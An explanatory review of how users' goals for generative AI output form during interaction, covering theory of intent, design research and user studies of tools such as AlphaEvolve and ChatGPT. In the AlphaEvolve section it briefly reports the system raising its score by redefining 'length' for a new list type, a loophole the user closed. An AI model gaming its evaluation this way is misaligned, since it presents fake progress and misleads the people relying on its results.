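# User goals that form during interaction with generative AI

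## Three reasons why a request can be vague

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code or designs (the output) in response to a person's request (the prompt). They use a generative model, a program that has learned the patterns in a very large set of examples and can produce new material that fits those patterns. Many people start without quite knowing what they want. They ask for something, look at the output, and find out from their own reactions what it should have been like.

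A user's goal, which researchers usually call "intent", is what the user wants the output to be like, from the broad aim (an essay about a hard lesson) to particular requirements (under 800 words, no moral at the end). A prompt can be vague about this goal because the user left out something they know, something they don't care about, or something they haven't decided yet.

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) motivates a method of training assistants with the example of a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft has a neutral, formal tone. After a few lines the user feels that it is wrong, cannot say why, and tries "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant sensibly asks what type of unique tone, but the user isn't sure, beyond wanting something different. The next draft is too intimate and emotional, and the toned-down revision is too distant. It takes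 several more turns for the user to arrive at what they want, an essay that reveals something personal but keeps its emotions in check.

The assistant could not have known from the prompt that its question would fail. Two other people might have typed the same words in different situations. One writes for a family newsletter in which every piece is dry and jokey, and forgot to mention that tone. The other is testing a web page layout and needs 600 words of any readable text.

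*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 198 interactive AI systems, defines these positions precisely. The definitions start from the idea in the philosophy of mind that a desire has conditions of satisfaction, which are whatever would have to be true for the desire to be fulfilled. A system that writes an essay has to settle many details that the prompt doesn't mention. For each detail, we can ask whether the user's conditions of satisfaction sort the possible choices into acceptable and unacceptable.

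The newsletter writer's conditions already separate good tones from bad. This user has "a specific answer in mind that has not been conveyed", so the tone is *underexpressed*. For the person testing a layout, any reasonable tone will do. The tone is *underconstrained*, whether the user left it open on purpose or never thought about it. The essay writer's conditions do not yet separate good tones from bad, but this user is not indifferent. If shown alternatives, they would accept some and reject others, and would form the missing condition in the process. Ram and colleagues call such a detail "indeterminate". *Unformed* is a more everyday word for the same thing.

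Ram and colleagues used these definitions to classify designs, because a published description of a program doesn't show what its users were thinking. Their labels therefore record what each designer assumed about users. Applying the labels to actual people would require some way of telling the cases apart.

### What happens when the assistant asks

If the AI asks "what tone do you want?", the newsletter writer gives a useful answer and the next draft improves. The layout tester stops to read the question and answers "whatever", which changes nothing. The essay writer doesn't have an answer.

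A little decision theory shows what goes wrong. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question by how much its answer can be expected to improve the result:

value of asking = expected worth of the best output with the answer − expected worth of the best output without it

Their example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table is probably the better question. Now put some made-up numbers on the essay. Suppose the assistant thinks a jokey tone and a solemn one equally likely to be right, and suppose the right tone makes the essay worth 10 to the user and the wrong one 4. Guessing yields 7 on average. If the newsletter writer answers, the assistant can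 be sure of 10, so the question is worth 3. To the layout tester both tones are worth 10, and the question is worth 10 − 10 = 0. With the essay writer, "not sure" leaves the assistant where it was, at 7, and the question is worth 0 again. But the layout tester is getting a good result anyway. The essay writer isn't, and a better one is still there to be had by some route other than asking. (Even this is generous to the formula, which gives every output a definite worth to the user from the start. For someone whose goal is unformed, that is a doubtful assumption.)

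The design of Pranav and colleagues' own experiments limits them to underexpressed goals. They took complete descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A second program played the user and answered questions from the full description. An assistant trained on this material got better at asking questions. In a study with 76 people trying to match reference images, it helped them get closer to the images with fewer questions and in less time. However, these people had an image to work from, unlike someone who has not yet imagined the image they want.

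The formula also leaves out some drawbacks of asking, such as using up the user's patience. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) includes instructions for a shopping assistant in which each question reduces the shopper's patience and each refused purchase reduces it by twice as much.

According to the same instructions, showing a product can reveal as much as asking a question, because a shopper who dislikes it will say what is wrong. But the essay writer disliked the draft and could not say why.

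Even when a clarifying question improves the output, it can also make the user less likely to notice the remaining faults. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or arranging a group dinner. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it replied. Two of the three replies each person saw broke a requirement in the written brief. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the replies and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones.

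### A test for telling the cases apart

The three reasons can usually be told apart by whether the user can say what they want before seeing any options, and whether they reject any options once they see them. If the user can say what they want immediately and then rejects drafts that don't fit, the goal was underexpressed. If they can't say and accept whatever they are given, the goal was underconstrained. If they can't say but still reject some drafts, the goal was unformed.

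Both observations are necessary because people often answer a question just to get past it. The layout tester might say "friendly, I suppose" and then accept a solemn draft without objecting. The options also have to be reasonable and differ from one another, because everyone rejects gibberish and three versions of the same paragraph reveal little.

A user's answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't prove that they had that answer before they were asked, because the question itself shows them options. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each clarifying question came with two ready-made options, each with a benefit and a drawback. One question was whether to install a smart lock oneself or have someone else do it. Participants were working from a brief, and many may well have had no view until they read the choices.

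The question must also be about what the user wants. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software engineering, gives the example of an assistant that asks about the internal state of a cache manager (the part of a program that handles temporarily stored data). Most users wouldn't know this technical fact, but they may still have a settled goal, such as getting the program to stop crashing.

The test applies to one detail at a time. A single essay can have a word limit that the user forgot to mention, a minor character whose name could be anything, and a tone that the user hasn't decided on yet.

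### Leaving details open

It is normal and reasonable to start with an incomplete goal. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory on the observation that people's plans are normally partial. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a person who decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but postpones deciding which route to take and which credit card to use. She is still committed to the plan, which gives her something definite to reason about and rules out conflicting plans. But she has limited time to think and can't fully predict her day, so working out every detail in advance would be wasted effort. She only has to settle each detail by the time she needs it.

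Ram and colleagues find this partiality in underconstrained and unformed goals alike. They distinguish the two by whether the open detail is one that the user needs to settle at all. (They also stretch the idea a little. The book buyer leaves open how to get the book, whereas the essay writer leaves open what the essay should be like.)

*Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions* (Ferrero, 2016) illustrates that distinction with two cases. In the first, someone offers you a tray with two cookies. You want one and don't mind which, so your intention to take one or the other is complete as it stands, and it doesn't matter what makes you reach left or right. In the second, a traveller will go either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria, both at the same time. The traveller cares which trip they take but can't yet tell which is better. They expect to find out, and may reasonably pay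 to keep both possible in the meantime.

Picking a cookie for someone is a small courtesy, but booking the traveller's flight to Italy takes a decision away from them. Similarly, an assistant that silently chooses a tone does the layout tester a small courtesy but takes a decision away from the essay writer. The essay writer is in one way worse off than Ferrero's traveller, who at least knows the two options.

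### Knowing more than one can tell

The border between underexpressed and unformed goals is harder to draw because some knowledge is tacit. Michael Polanyi (1966), in *The Tacit Dimension*, starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1964), in the lecture *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, had given the standard examples. We can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing that they do it by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Telling a beginner this formula doesn't help them ride.

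Tastes and standards can also be tacit. Ram and colleagues mention a parent who knows exactly what counts as their toddler "getting into mischief" but can't state the criteria to a monitoring system. They class this as underexpressed because the answer exists. Yet the parent would fail the first half of the test because they couldn't put the answer into words, and would then reject some of the options on sight. Those two observations alone don't distinguish the parent from someone with an unformed goal.

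Letting people answer with an example helps. The Gensors system accepts pictures from users who know a condition but can't put it into words. Similarly, an essay writer who can produce an essay they admire and say "like this" had more of a goal than they had stated. But this only works for people who have an example available.

Polanyi's lecture also describes an experiment that shows what a full solution would require. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but could not identify the syllables when asked. We can call this knowledge because the experimenters had an independent record of which syllables came before a shock. Nobody has such a record of the tone a user wants for an essay, so when the user says "yes, that's it", we can't tell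 from those words whether the user had that standard all along or formed it over the last four drafts.

### Tasks with and without a settled goal

The distinction matters for any program that works towards a target, the standard by which an output counts as a success. An intent-inference model estimates what a user wants from their words, choices or behaviour; given "maybe a unique tone?", it might rate an intimate tone as more likely than a comic one. A reward model learns from human ratings or comparisons to score outputs, and developers use the scores to train a generative model. An estimate of the tone can be right or wrong if the tone is underexpressed, but there is nothing for it to match yet if the tone is unformed. Researchers sometimes supply the answer themselves. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to play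 the user, with instructions stating that it knows "exactly what you meant".

That describes real users fairly well for many tasks. Someone who wants 12 miles in kilometres has a settled goal, and it is seldom worth asking how many decimal places they want. Someone formatting a list of references usually does too. They may forget to name the citation style, but the journal has already set it, and one question is enough to find out which it is.

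Writing and design often start differently, as Kim and colleagues note, because people work out what they need by looking at possible results. The same is true of exploratory research. Someone who asks for an overview of why a city's rents have risen may not know whether they care about planning law, interest rates or migration until they have read about each. These tasks still have settled parts, such as a deadline or a page limit. Even a list of references can leave a question undecided, such as whether to include works that the author read but didn't cite.

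## How seeing a draft changes what a person wants

People who start with only a rough aim can still end up with something they like, usually after several rounds of output and reaction. They see an output, react to it, often with nothing more definite than "not this", and look for the reason. That reason becomes a new requirement for the next output. The essay writer needed several rounds to settle on a tone.

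Psychologists and design researchers described this cycle decades before generative AI, in people who wrote and drew their own drafts.

### From a rough aim to a first draft

The cycle begins with a situation, such as a school that needs a building or a friend who is retiring, and with whatever the person already wants. The person first turns these into an aim just definite enough to start work on.

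Around 1980, John Hayes and Linda Flower studied writers by asking them to think aloud while composing, then searching the transcripts for evidence of what each writer was trying to do. In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower (1980) reported that writing is directed at goals, that its processes form a hierarchy and can interrupt one another, and that the act of writing may change the goals themselves. Their model of composing did not yet cover this change in goals, though it covered the other findings.

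A central claim of Flower and Hayes's *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981) is that writers build a network of goals as they compose. Smaller goals, such as opening with an anecdote, serve broad ones, such as interesting a teenage reader. Writers keep adding smaller goals, and sometimes they replace a main goal because of something they learned by writing. The method relies on what writers report, so it misses what they aren't conscious of. Hayes and Flower learned little about how writers form sentences, for example, because writers hardly notice themselves doing it.

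If goals change along the way, the first plan can guide the work only loosely. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) argued that people derive plans from acting in particular situations, where they respond to other people and events as they go. On this view, people consult a plan as a resource rather than run it as a program. Suchman's 1987 book compares a plan to a map, which helps travellers but doesn't control their movements.

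This step fails if the aim is too vague to produce a draft worth reacting to, or if people hold on to the aim too firmly, as an architecture student called Petra did. Donald Schön's *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation* (1983) analyses a twenty-minute review of her work by her teacher, Quist. Petra was designing an elementary school for a sloping site and had assumed that the building's shape must follow the contours of the land. The shape wouldn't fit the slope, and she was stuck.

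### Reacting to the draft

Petra had done better with the classrooms. She first drew six small units, judged them "too small in scale to do much with", and changed them into three L shapes, each holding two grades. In *Designing as Reflective Conversation with the Materials of a Design Situation*, Schön (1992) treats this change as a small example of designing, in which the designer looks at the drawing, changes something, and looks again.

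People react to a draft by judging it against some standard. Schön, following the architect Christopher Alexander, stresses that they need only recognise that something doesn't fit, and whether a change makes it better or worse, even if they can't state the standard.

Petra had only wanted larger shapes, but in the new drawing of the Ls she also noticed that neighbouring grades were now next to each other, that the space felt like a "home base", and that there were outdoor areas the children could use. She liked all of this. Schön calls such unplanned effects the situation's "back-talk". He says she hadn't asked for them at the start because she hadn't realised that the change would affect them, and because nobody can think through every consequence of a design at once. By starting with one concern and taking up others as they appeared, she kept the problem small enough to work on.

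However, people can only react to what they notice. Schön and a colleague gave several architects the same outline of a library and asked for advice about its entrances. One architect noticed that a wall stepped in by five feet and made this central to her later thinking, while others never saw it. Another saw the outline as three pods around a middle, then realised he could also see it as two Ls back to back, which gave him a different problem to solve.

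### From a reaction to a new requirement

After rejecting a draft, a person next needs to say what is wrong with it in terms someone can act on, and people often get stuck here. Petra told Quist that you can look at a shape and know it's wrong, "but it's very hard to get down to the reason". Quist said the slope was too irregular to give the building any order, so she should impose a geometry of her own and see what followed. As he drew, a gallery that Petra had treated as a passageway became the main feature of the design. This gave Petra a new goal, though it was at least as much Quist's idea as hers.

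People can also misidentify what is wrong with a draft. The essay writer guessed at the problem with the formal draft ("Maybe a unique tone?"), and the resulting essay was too intimate. A wrong guess like this is still useful if the next draft errs in the opposite direction, because the two drafts together narrow down what the writer wants.

Petra's case is weaker evidence than Schön suggests. She described her changes afterwards to a teacher reviewing her work, so she had reason to present lucky effects as merits. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the Design Process*, avoided this problem by recording designers as they worked. They asked nine industrial designers, with 5 to 20 years' experience, to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. Each had two and a half hours and thought aloud on camera. Facts about passengers, cleaners, materials and other topics were on separate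 sheets, which the designers had to ask for by topic. Five design teachers then scored the results.

After 26 minutes, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He realised that the train already had something of the kind, its toilets, and asked how they worked. He was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the track. He adopted the new goal of changing that as well, and began to design a container that would suck in litter and compress it. His idea for a solution had led him to a question, and the answer gave him a goal that he hadn't had when he read the brief. His design received the highest score for creativity. (All nine designers reinterpreted the brief in some way, so the scores can't show that doing so makes a design better.)

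Dorst and Cross concluded that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, a pattern known as co-evolution, rather than defining the problem before searching for a solution. Requirements can disappear in the process. One designer expanded the job from a bin to a whole system, cut it back again, and, because time was short, dropped the idea of building the bin into a seat.

People can also feel that a requirement is more personal than it is. Newspapers made up 40% of what was in the bins, and all nine designers thought of collecting them separately. Each presented this as original, although all 21 students in an earlier study with the same brief had the same idea.

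Designers differ in how much they work this way. Kruger and Cross also analysed nine experienced industrial designers working on one task and identified four strategies, including one driven by the problem and one driven by possible solutions. They found no straightforward link between strategy and the quality of the design.

### Another draft, or good enough

The person then asks for another draft that meets the new requirement and keeps everything already settled. That draft may meet the requirement but spoil something else. Quist, for example, warned Petra that putting the administration block in the wrong place would ruin the whole idea. If nothing is badly wrong, the person has to decide whether to stop revising.

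The economist Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed that people take the first option that reaches their aspiration level, their standard for a satisfactory option, rather than comparing every option to find the best. Someone selling a house, for example, might set a price and accept an offer that beats it. Simon suggested, as "a vague principle", that the level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't. Someone asking an AI for new drafts may therefore stop because the draft has improved or because several failures have lowered their standards.

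The house seller's price moves up and down, but the seller always prefers more money. Simon also wrote that experience may alter what the chooser values, a deeper kind of change that he left out of his formal model. An organism, he wrote, "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". The essay writer's change was more like this. Reading an intimate draft mainly showed them that intimacy mattered, rather than making them more or less demanding about it.

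### What changes when a system makes the draft

Generative systems speed up this cycle, and they also take the making of the draft out of the user's hands.

A generated draft looks finished. Petra's six squares were obviously a sketch and left most decisions open. A generated wedding speech has an opening, jokes and a closing line, which involve dozens of decisions the user never considered. The full draft gives the user more to react to, but it may also make it harder to notice that those decisions are still open.

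Drafts also take very little effort to produce, so a user can ask for five versions of something that would have taken an afternoon to write once. Simon's principle predicts that the user will become choosier if decent versions come easily and will settle for less if none are decent. Reading and judging the drafts still takes time.

Finally, the user can't predict what the system will do. When Petra changed the classrooms, she knew what she had changed and could judge its effect. A user who asks for a warmer speech may also get new jokes and a different ending, and the same prompt can produce a different speech the next time. If the result is better, they can't be sure that warmth was the reason, so working out the reason for their reaction, already the hard step, becomes harder.

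### The gulf of envisioning

In psychologist Donald Norman's standard model of how people use machines, a person sets a goal, forms an intention, plans and performs the actions, and then perceives, interprets and evaluates the result. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) observe that interface designers mostly took the forming of intentions for granted, since someone who clicks "Bold" presumably wants bold text. A language model gives users little to click, so their remaining work is to decide what to ask for. The *gulf of envisioning* is the gap between a user's initial idea and a prompt that anticipates the model's abilities well enough to get a good result.

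The gulf has three parts, and someone who types the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" faces all of them. The *capability gap* is the difficulty of working out how the task should be done, in a form the model can carry out. People who write a toast themselves often choose which stories to tell and when to turn serious as they write. Someone who hands over the writing has to make those choices beforehand or leave them to the model.

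The *instruction gap* is the difficulty of putting the choices into words. The user might add "make it funny", or tell the model to act as a best friend or as the host of the event. Small changes in wording can produce very different toasts, and the user can't easily predict which wording will work.

The *intentionality gap* appears when a user asks a model for a toast and receives a draft. The user has gone straight from having a goal to judging a result, without planning or writing anything. They may have no clear idea of what the toast should be about, so they struggle to say whether or how the model could do better.

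Subramonyam and colleagues recommend *envisioning*, or imagining how one would do the task, before writing the prompt. Their improved prompt asks for a heartwarming five-minute toast for a best friend's retirement party, with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course. They accept that this effort isn't worthwhile when any adequate toast will do.

The advice fits poorly with Schön's account, in which designers find out what they want by making something. To support it, Subramonyam and colleagues cite an early study of artists drawing still lifes, in which those who rearranged and handled the objects produced more original and better drawings. But these artists were exploring with real objects, which is close to what Schön describes. Thinking ahead probably helps most with things the user can recall, such as Taylor's golf, and less with things they have yet to react to. The three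 gaps come from earlier psychology and an analysis of existing interfaces, so they are a theory of where users struggle, not a measurement of how often they do.

### The case for poor communication

A simpler explanation of the whole cycle is that users know what they want from the start but communicate it badly. Petra's remark that putting neighbouring grades together was what she "wanted to do educationally anyway" offers some support for this. If so, the drawing only reminded her of a wish she had left out.

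This explanation covers much of the cycle. It holds that the user's aim is complete and only the description is rough, so "not this" means that the draft misses a standard the user already holds. It can also account for a long search for the reason, because people find tacit standards hard to put into words. It fits the instruction gap too, which is a communication problem by definition.

Poor communication explains new requirements less well. The designer who wanted to replace the train's toilets had not forgotten to mention them, because he didn't know how they worked until he asked. He may always have disliked filth, but someone equally disgusted could have decided that toilets were outside the job. Whether such a general attitude amounts to already having the goal is a philosophical dispute. Poor communication also doesn't explain why his colleague gave up the seat idea, which he did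 because he was short of time.

Schön warns against "historical revisionism", or reading back into the start of a process what emerged only at its end. In his example, a student working out the area of a parallelogram for the first time may eventually see that a triangle cut from one end fits the other and makes a rectangle. The triangle then seems obvious, and it is easy to think that it was part of the problem as she first saw it. Suchman similarly argues that saying people act in accordance with their goals only repeats that their actions are purposeful, and doesn't explain how they get from one action to the next.

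Kreminski and Chung (2024) point out in *Intent Elicitation in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity* that creative tools can't readily distinguish users who haven't stated everything they want from users who aren't sure what they want. In both cases, the user writes a vague prompt, rejects a draft and then adds a requirement.

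## What studies of people using generative AI have observed

A user who adds a requirement may have formed a new goal, found better words for an old one, or learned that the system responds better to a different kind of request. Researchers have observed people adding requirements in mathematics, programming, design and writing, and some studies distinguish these explanations better than others.

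### Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite a computer program thousands of times, building on the versions that score best. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that scores each new version. This function is the system's target, so AlphaEvolve improves whatever the function measures.

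In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave 11 mathematicians from US and European universities access to AlphaEvolve for three months. After a 45-minute introduction, each mathematician worked on their own problems in combinatorics, geometry or probability. Together they set up more than 2,300 experiments, and several of them published papers on what they found. The researchers interviewed the mathematicians after three or four weeks and analysed their messages and experiment settings.

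Most of the mathematicians began with a short description, had an assistant turn it into code, and ran a quick test to see what was wrong. One deliberately put little thought into the description, expecting that correcting the assistant's guess would take less effort. The mathematicians usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. A typical participant started with short runs and adjusted the set-up before committing to a run of several days.

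Bäuerle and colleagues use the term *intentmaking* for discovering, defining and refining an experiment's goals by working with the system. It alternates with *sensemaking*, or interpreting the results, for example by checking whether a rising score reflects real progress.

The main example is a conversation between a mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team. The mathematician apparently wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. (A hyperplane divides a space of any dimension in two, as a line divides a flat sheet.) The search was making no progress, and the team member thought the scores gave it too little information, since a near miss scored no better than a very poor attempt. The mathematician asked about partial scores, so that 5.1 would mean a solution used six hyperplanes but was close to needing only five. The mathematician said that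 counting the edges cut was a natural way to do this, but that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The team member then suggested allowing missed edges at a high penalty, which would let the search explore more freely while still favouring complete solutions.

The two of them had to renegotiate the scoring rule because the original did not guide the search, but the mathematician seems to have wanted a complete solution throughout. The remark about the 99% case was a warning against settling for a convenient substitute.

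Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish *domain experimentation*, in which users learn about their problem, from *instrument experimentation*, in which they learn how the tool behaves. The researchers count adjusting penalties as calibrating the instrument, like a laboratory scientist ruling out errors in the equipment.

In many of the most vivid examples, users changed what they asked for while their goal stayed the same. One participant found that the system had raised its score by creating a new type of list and redefining what "length" meant for it. The participant had to close the loophole, but was still looking for the same thing. Experienced users inside Google DeepMind studied kissing numbers, the greatest number of equal balls that can touch a central one. They found that the system did better when they asked it to improve a search program and its starting points together than when they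 asked it for an arrangement of balls.

The mathematicians also learned about mathematics. They looked through successful programs for the underlying idea, hoping to apply it to other problems, which could well give someone a new goal. But the study doesn't break down its 2,300 experiments by purpose. Its conditions were also unusual, because participants had no strict limits on computing costs and could ask the people who built the system how to frame their problems.

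### Programming by conversation

In "vibe coding", a programmer tells an AI what to build and judges the result mostly by running it, with little attention to the code. For *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) collected 35 videos of people doing this and analysed five in detail. The five show four developers thinking aloud for about eight and a half hours in total.

Most of the developers had a goal before they wrote their first prompt. One, who was building a website to help international students apply for jobs, had already chosen the main features, the technology, the login method and a way to make money. But in every video, the developer's ideas grew beyond the original plan.

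The developers' goals grew in different ways. One developer, who was building a jobs website, noticed that the login button was missing, but he had already planned for people to log in, so the draft had failed to meet an old requirement. Another tested a chat application and realized it needed a stop button, which he hadn't planned. A third was making a diagram and decided on the spot to animate it. Sarkar and Drosos think this idea depended on how the AI happened to structure the code, and that different code might have led to a different idea.

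They also describe *context momentum*, in which early prompts and outputs steer everything that follows. In a video outside the main analysis, a user building a currency application asked for historical exchange rates. The AI provided a way to look up rates for a single date, and the user accepted it. When the user later asked for a range of dates elsewhere in the application, the new code still fetched rates for only one date.

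According to Sarkar and Drosos, this user had wanted a date range from the start but hadn't said so. That is plausible, but the later request alone doesn't prove it. The user may have been content with single dates until they tried the feature and saw its limits.

Sarkar and Drosos call their analysis preliminary. It covers only a few developers, who had chosen to film themselves for an audience. Having an audience may have encouraged them to improvise or to make their decisions sound neater than they were.

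### Designing screens, 3D worlds and images

In *The GenUI Study* (Chen, Knearem and Li, 2025), 37 employees of a large software company used a tool that turns written descriptions into mock-ups of app screens. The participants were 11 designers, 7 user researchers, 7 product managers and 12 software engineers. Each spent at least two hours over a week on an imaginary app for "mindful micro-activities", kept a diary and gave an interview.

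Many participants had no settled goal because the researchers had assigned the project. One user researcher didn't know what a mindful micro-activity was and hoped the tool would generate something to start from. A product manager thought of a new app while looking at an early design, and doubted that working on the requirements document alone would have led to the idea.

But some goals became clearer before the tool had produced anything. While writing a prompt for a screen where people could change the length of their breaks, the same product manager realised that other things should be adjustable too. An engineer said that writing a prompt and choosing styles "got me started thinking about what I wanted". These reports support Subramonyam and colleagues' advice to imagine the task before prompting.

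Participants also learned how their words could be interpreted. One product manager asked for a "modern" look, got a very clean-looking app that wasn't what they had in mind, and decided to avoid the word when describing the app to colleagues. The experience changed how they described the app but not what they wanted it to look like.

In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) studied 24 people, mostly students, who used the commercial tool Marble to make 3D environments they could walk around in. They could create any world they liked, but only with text. Before prompting, they described aloud the world they intended to make, and few studies record users' goals this early.

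Participants found it easy to convey a theme or mood but hard to specify layout and scale. When they revised a prompt, they mostly added things, such as beach chairs, "night time" or "Asian people and festival". Seeing the first generated world may have made them want these things, or they may have wanted them from the start and left them out of the first prompt. Comparing each addition with the person's original spoken description would help to distinguish the two, although people can leave things out of that description too. Pyae's analysis focused on recurring themes in what participants said and did.

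The finished worlds are also poor evidence of what people ended up wanting. Each world usually took 8 to 16 minutes to generate and used credits, so some participants stopped while they still had changes in mind. One participant asked for a night scene with a single table and three people on sofas, which the system did not reliably produce.

*IdeaBlocks* (2025) followed seven people with design experience as they spent 40 minutes exploring mascot images for their company or university department. The researchers collected 158 records, each containing what the participant wanted, what the system did and how well the participant thought the result matched. Such records can show a stated wish changing from one step to the next, but not whether the person now wants something different or has described the same wish more accurately.

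For comparison, *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) studied people whose goal was fixed. Participants saw an image and were asked to reproduce it by prompting. Even with several chances to edit their prompts, they produced an image closer to the original only 62% of the time. A program that edited their first prompts without any information about the image achieved more than half as much improvement.

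People revise their prompts a lot even when they know exactly what they want, and their results can improve partly by luck. A long series of revisions is therefore weak evidence that someone's goal has changed.

### How writers revise their requests

Chat logs can cover far more people than interviews, and they record what people do without a researcher present. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. The study found 275,635 requests for stories and linked those with similar wording into 24,291 "edit trees", which show how people revised one request into others. In 94.2% of cases, the revised request was in a different conversation from the request it was based on, so studies that look at one conversation at a time miss most of these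 revisions.

A language model labelled 165,846 edits, and human checkers agreed with 91% of the labels in a sample. About 40% of the edits concerned the plot. About 45% added new material, 11% removed material, and the rest changed existing text. One user turned a Canadian sitcom into a Korean family drama, and another replaced a video game character with Thor.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether people's requests become more distinctive as they revise, as might be expected if they were gradually working out a personal vision. In 600 trees that each contained at least three revisions in a row, they measured how unusual the vocabulary was compared with other users'. Between the start and the end, they found no change in the distinctiveness of the requests and only a small increase in that of the stories.

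This measure could easily miss a goal becoming clearer, because a writer who changes "sad" to "restrained" has made an important decision without using a rare word. The edits are also hard to interpret. Someone who swaps a sitcom for a family drama may have enjoyed the sitcom and want another story. The study found signs that some people were editing for this reason. Among people who requested both sexually explicit and other stories, the explicit requests had edit trees 1.78 times as large as the others, and refusals by the model didn't fully explain the difference.

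Deshmukh and colleagues also left out requests to revise a story within a conversation, such as "make it about a cat", which are often the most direct reactions to a draft. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports how common such requests are in WildChat. In conversations with more than one turn, about 27% of users' messages repeated a request with some feedback, 40% made a new request, and only about 1% gave positive feedback.

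People often respond to an output by asking for changes, but "try again with feedback" could describe someone correcting a mistake, revealing a preference they already had or acting on a new one. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) instead uses logs to examine whether the user or the AI contributed each requirement.

### Criteria drift

People who have to judge many outputs run into a similar problem. A company that uses a language model to write product descriptions, for example, needs rules for telling good descriptions from bad, preferably rules a program can check. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen that suggests such rules and compares them with the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. They watched nine professionals use it for up to 40 minutes each, mostly on a task in which a model picked out well-known names from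 100 tweets.

As the participants graded more outputs, they redefined some of their criteria and changed the overall set, and several wanted to change grades they had already given. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. The problem is circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. One participant who graded first found rules that weren't in the prompt. Another, who had started with criteria, said everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

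In some cases, people may have been recognising standards they already had. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that EvalGen's suggestions matched what they wanted, and the researchers noted that participants were delighted when it suggested a criterion they had struggled to put into words. But people can also adopt a sensible suggestion so readily that it feels like their own.

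Later studies have also found that criteria change, but they disagree on how much and why. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) examined how domain experts and ordinary users revised their criteria while reviewing outputs. Its researchers ask whether the criteria really drifted or people were responding to the particular outputs they saw. For example, someone who happens to see several rambling answers may add a rule about length that they wouldn't otherwise have considered important. Language models also tended to base their criteria on the outputs they were given. Giving different people different outputs would be one way to check how much the criteria depend on the examples.

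*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) found modest drift in users' criteria. Its tool, Attune, drew up criteria from examples before users began adjusting scores. At this early stage, users added only a few criteria and seldom deleted any. One user added the patient's age to a criterion about blood loss after noticing that losing blood is more serious for children. The user may well have known this already and needed a case to bring it to mind.

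*iRULER* (2026) describes people applying their own scoring guides to writing samples, then finding logical flaws in the guides and sharpening their wording. The researchers compare this to criteria drift, but also say that participants were checking the results against their "internal standards". If those standards stayed the same, the revised guides only described them better.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) has a stronger design, with ratings of research ideas collected in two waves and a set of control ideas as a fixed point of comparison. This let the researchers separate a change in the raters' standards from a change in the quality of the ideas, and they concluded that the standards had drifted. However, the raters were judging research ideas in general, not working out what they wanted for a project of their own. Standards can also shift between two dates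 for reasons unrelated to the outputs people saw.

### When users already know what they want

Repeated drafts can annoy someone with a settled goal. The user researcher who had hoped the interface tool would give them a starting point later said it was useful "when not knowing what I want", but much less useful when they knew exactly what they wanted.

Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Space*, interviewed or collected written feedback from eight people who used language models intensively for work. Six were frustrated that they couldn't make a small change without risking the rest of the output. One wanted to adjust a single paragraph and received a completely different version of the whole essay. Another sometimes had a draft that was "90% right" and was afraid to ask for the rest. Seven often edited outputs by hand to avoid asking for another version.

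These users' logs would be misleading, because a person who is afraid to ask for another change stops sending messages, just as a satisfied person does.

Seven of the eight people also found it hard to explore alternatives without losing their place or cluttering the conversation. So the same people sometimes wanted to explore and sometimes wanted one precise correction.

### How to tell a changed goal from a better description

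Interviews and think-aloud sessions rely on people's own accounts of why they changed a request, while log studies rely on coders who infer the reason from the text. *ToMigo* (2026), a study of an image design tool with 32 participants, treats developing an intent and communicating it as separate questions. But the study excluded one participant whose questionnaire and interview answers contradicted each other, and even a consistent participant may not know whether they developed their intent or only communicated it better.

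A better experiment would measure people's judgements as well as their descriptions of what they want. People who need a wedding toast could first describe the toast they want and then mark 40 sample toasts as acceptable or unacceptable. Half would then spend an hour developing their own toast with an AI, while the other half did something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone would write a new description and judge the same 40 toasts again.

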